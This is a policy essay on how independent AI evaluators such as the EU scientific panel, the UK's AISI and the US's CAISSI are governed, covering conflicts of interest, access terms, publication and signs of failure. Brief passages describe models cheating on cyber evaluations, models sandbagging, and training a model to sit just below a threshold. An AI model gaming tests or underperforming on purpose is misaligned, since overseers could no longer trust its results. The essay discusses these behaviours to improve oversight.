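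The EU has written unusually detailed rules for its scientific panel, the independent experts who can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. The Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

The European Commission set the final rules for its scientific panel in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that these rules differed significantly from the draft, including on conflicts of interest. The table compares both versions with what the Irish Council for Civil Liberties requested in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024).

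| | Draft | ICCL's request | Final rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | No financial or other interests in an AI provider | Exclude anyone who declares a conflict | No job or contract with a provider during the term, and members declare other interests |
| Time for the AI Office to answer the panel | No limit | A maximum | Two weeks from a complete request |
| The office's decisions | No duty to publish | Publish them with reasons | Regular reports to the EU's AI Board on requests for information |
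| Trade secrets | The office weighs them before giving the panel information | Remove this limit | The limit remains |

ICCL therefore got its deadline but a weaker condition on conflicts of interest. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) describes the new condition as narrower because it requires independence from model providers rather than the absence of any conflict.

The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) asks applicants about jobs, consultancy and research funding over the previous five years, as well as patents and close relatives' interests. They must also declare any investment in a company that is worth more than €10,000 or carries at least 5 percent of the voting rights. Someone with €9,000 in each of five AI companies could leave those holdings undeclared. If officials find a conflict, they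 can reject the applicant, or appoint them but exclude them from particular discussions and votes. The Commission publishes members' declarations.

Past work in the industry doesn't disqualify anyone. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists members including Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, and Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of the private evaluator Apollo Research. Both know things about testing frontier models that are hard to learn outside the industry.

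ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argues that the Commission can't "actively manage" conflicts when companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics, and that companies will win court challenges if the panel isn't impartial. Tech Policy Press's *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* replies that the best researchers often have some contact with industry, such as a grant or a testing contract. That needn't matter if enough members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group.

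Requiring the panel to be impartial as a group is reasonable for alerts, which need votes from at least 31 of the 60 members. It works less well for tasks that the Commission gives to a rapporteur and two contributors, because one person with ties to the company would be a third of the team. The Commission can consider conflicts when it chooses the three. Applying ICCL's stricter rule only to those three would exclude far fewer experts than applying it to the whole panel.

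The rules do less to protect the panel from the Commission. The Commission appoints the members and the chair and chooses who works on each task. The panel's secretariat, which the Commission provides, can withhold an opinion to protect the "strategic interests of the Union". The Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are apparently not paid for it.

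### Rules for an evaluator's own staff

The panel's rules let a member join an AI company the day after her term ends. A waiting period would weaken the temptation to please a future employer. The tester in the earlier example stood to gain £600,000 over three years by moving to a frontier company. If she had to stay in her old job for the first of those years, the move would be worth £400,000. What she knows about rival companies' unreleased models would also have time to become outdated, which may make those companies more willing to share.

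Britain requires civil servants to get permission for some outside jobs after they leave, and the government can make them wait before starting. But a long wait would deter some of the recruits an evaluator most needs. A less burdensome rule would stop a tester from working on a company's models as soon as she starts talking to it about a job. That rule wouldn't cover a tester who hopes to work for the company but hasn't yet acted on it.

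Rotating testers is hard when there are so few companies, but an evaluator could instead rotate the person who approves the final report. That person would judge the evidence without having spent the past year on calls with the company's engineers. The EU panel has a mild version of this rule. Its chair can serve only two terms, though ordinary members can renew theirs repeatedly.

Declarations of interest miss small favours. One academic whom Wei and colleagues interviewed pointed to speaking invitations and other opportunities too minor for ethics rules to cover. A public log of meetings would catch some of these contacts. The Commission already registers senior officials' meetings, and another interviewee said that 77 percent of those about AI in 2023 were with industry. But an engineer may not make an informal call if she knows it will appear in the log.

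### Access terms and company edits

A reader can't judge an evaluation without knowing what the company allowed. An evaluator could publish its access agreements, including which model version it gets, how long it has access, what the company may delete, and how the company can end access. METR disclosed its main terms when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

In the United States, by contrast, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents about the voluntary testing framework. The office had reached an agreement in September with Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

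Companies might agree to less if rivals could see the terms. A standard agreement for every company would reduce that problem, but its terms would probably be limited to what the most reluctant company would accept.

The agreement should let companies remove only details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret. Even those two exceptions can be very broad, as Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's November assessment showed.

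The evaluator can limit this by asking the company to explain what harm each passage would cause and sending disputes to an outsider with security clearance. It can also tell readers how many passages it removed and whether its conclusions depend on them. These steps take time, and some companies will respond by sharing less.

### Getting findings used

An evaluator can guard against academic abstraction by naming the decision and the decision-maker before a study starts. The EU does this by requiring national authorities that want the scientific panel's help to state their purpose and show that they need it. Such requirements can be too strict for exploratory work. A panel member who wants a company's documents needs the support of a third of the panel. She must also show that she can't do her task without the documents, which is hard before she knows what they contain.

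For this reason, an evaluator also needs to reserve a fixed share of its staff time, perhaps a fifth, for long-term research. Without a fixed share, each new model launch could take staff away from research, or research could slowly take up the time needed to test new models. In a busy month, the evaluator will have to leave some urgent tests undone while capable staff continue their long-term research.

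The evaluator and the decision-maker can also agree in advance on what result would require action. Suppose an energy regulator promises to tighten its security rules once a model can take over a simulated network in half of its attempts. Ten attempts would be too few to apply that rule, because a model that succeeds half the time on average would still succeed three or fewer times in about 17 percent of such tests. With 40 attempts, the chance of a success rate of 30 percent or lower falls below 1 percent, but the test costs four times as much.

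They must also agree on a computing budget, because AISI found that models solve harder tasks with more computing power. Thresholds go out of date, and Paskov and colleagues warn that rigid standards can do harm in such a fast-changing field. A company might also train its model to score just below a threshold.

A deadline tied to a model's release makes a finding more likely to arrive while the company can still act on it, but it also favours quick automated tests over several weeks of attacks by experts. Deadlines for the people who receive findings are easier to defend, but they need careful wording. The EU's AI Office must process an alert from the panel within two weeks, but the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel has provided any further information the office requests. The office can make such requests until it decides, so it could use them repeatedly to delay a decision.

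Staff exchanges help officials understand what a test result means for them. In April 2024 the British and American institutes signed an agreement that allowed transfers of expert staff, and AISI could do the same with regulators for energy, health and finance. Each secondment takes a scarce tester away from testing, and an official who joins the evaluator may bring her minister's preferences. Public money should pay for these posts. One of Wei's interviewees said some technical jobs in government depend on outside funding, which companies can help to provide.

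A duty to answer findings in public would do more than any of these rules to show whether anyone uses an evaluator's work. The FRONTIER Act would impose such a duty on AI companies. The EU's rules are weaker. The AI Office has to give the panel its reasons for refusing a request for information, but when it decides not to act on an alert, where an answer matters most, it only has to close the alert. Answering in public would take up officials' time, and the answers might become formulaic, but legislators could question even a formulaic reply.

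### Schedules, replication and outside review

Publishing on a fixed schedule makes it harder for a company or a minister to delay bad news. Official statisticians have long worked this way. If a minister wants to hold back an unemployment figure, the agency has to miss a publicly known release date. GAO's *Experts Identified Safeguards to Help Selected HHS Agencies* (2023) takes its definition of political interference from guidance for statistical agencies.

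AISI's general progress reports have become less frequent, though it published many more individual findings over the same period. It published its third progress report in February 2024, its fourth that May, a review of its first year in November 2024 and a review of 2025 more than a year later. If a report has no set date, a minister can delay it without anybody noticing. A publication schedule would make a delay noticeable, but it needs exceptions for urgent warnings and for faults that a company is still fixing.

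Outside replication checks both an evaluator's honesty and its methods. Paskov and colleagues recommend secure release of the test data, code and random seeds, along with a description of the computing environment. A second team should also read the record of what the model did, because a high score may come from cheating that the total doesn't reveal. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

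The British and American institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Kimi K3 together, which is a start, but planning a test together makes the teams less independent. If evaluators release their questions more widely, developers may train future models on them. An evaluator can therefore keep one set of questions secret for its own use and share a similar set.

Outsiders chosen by neither companies nor ministers should review the evaluator every few years. GAO used one possible method in its study of American health agencies. It hired the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to help identify experts, then made the final choice itself. GAO works for Congress, so the agencies' leaders had no say. An AI evaluator's reviewers would need security clearance, technical skill and no close ties to the industry, and few people meet all three requirements. The EU panel reviews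 its own rules of procedure every two years, but only in agreement with its secretariat.

### How could an outsider tell that a body is failing?

Five signs would help, although each can mislead. The table applies them to AISI and CAISSI as far as public information allows.

| Sign | AISI | CAISSI | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests refused or cut short | Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, and time ran out for some tests of GPT-6 Astra | No public figures | An evaluator that asks for little gets few refusals |
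| Time between a model's launch and the evaluator's own report | Under a week for Mythos Preview, 25 days for GPT-6 Astra | Public model reports paused since June, apart from one on China's Kimi K3 | The evaluator may have known the result long before the launch |
| Share of adverse findings published | Several published, total unknown | One published since June, total unknown | Few adverse findings may mean safe models or silent testers |
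| Where staff go next | Individual careers only | Individual careers only | Companies may hire the toughest testers |
| Decisions that cite a finding | OpenAI's fixes to GPT-5, Burnham's announcements on AI | Little apparent influence on the June restrictions on Anthropic's models | Ministers may cite only welcome findings, and private warnings leave no trace |

The record suggests that AISI sometimes says unwelcome things and that people sometimes act on them, but it can't show how often AISI stays silent. AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, but the titles and summaries on its blog up to late October 2026 name only 12, although results for others appear elsewhere.

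The same list gives a rough measure of how abstract AISI's work is. Of the 41 posts from January to late October 2026, six name a tested model in the title or summary. Most of the rest cover methods, software, partnerships and general trends. A low share of verdicts on specific models isn't necessarily worrying if the other work gets used. Other evaluators use AISI's software, and a study of a whole class of safeguards may help more companies than a verdict on one model.

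CAISSI's position looks more like political control than either of the other failures, because the White House ordered the pause and the center kept testing. Some of its work still reaches the public through companies. On 28 October, Scale, an AI data company, released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. It is the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

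DualChem is a mildly encouraging sign of usefulness because it has a clear intended user. It is harder to read as a sign of independence, because Meta, which makes frontier models, bought nearly half of Scale, the center's partner, in 2025. A benchmark from Scale also doesn't show what the center itself has found.

Outsiders could learn more by considering the signs together. If an evaluator publishes fewer adverse findings while universities and foreign institutes keep finding serious faults in the same models, the decline is suspicious. If refusals rise after a harsh report, companies are probably punishing candour. A growing number of publications that no decision cites suggests abstraction, although some of the research may simply be early.

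A more direct test would show whether an evaluator reports few problems because the models are safe or because its testers stay silent. AISI has run an auditing game to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. An outside reviewer could run a similar game on the evaluator. The reviewer would plant a known fault in a model, have a company submit it as an ordinary request, and check whether the testers found the fault and whether it appeared in the final report. A company would have to cooperate, and the testers would lose some time to a fake case.

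AISI could also publish a few totals each year, such as how many models it requested, how many it received and how many serious faults it found, along with its reasons for withholding any of those faults. None of this would help an attacker. But so few companies supply models that a careful reader might work out which had refused, and the companies would know this when AISI next asked for access.
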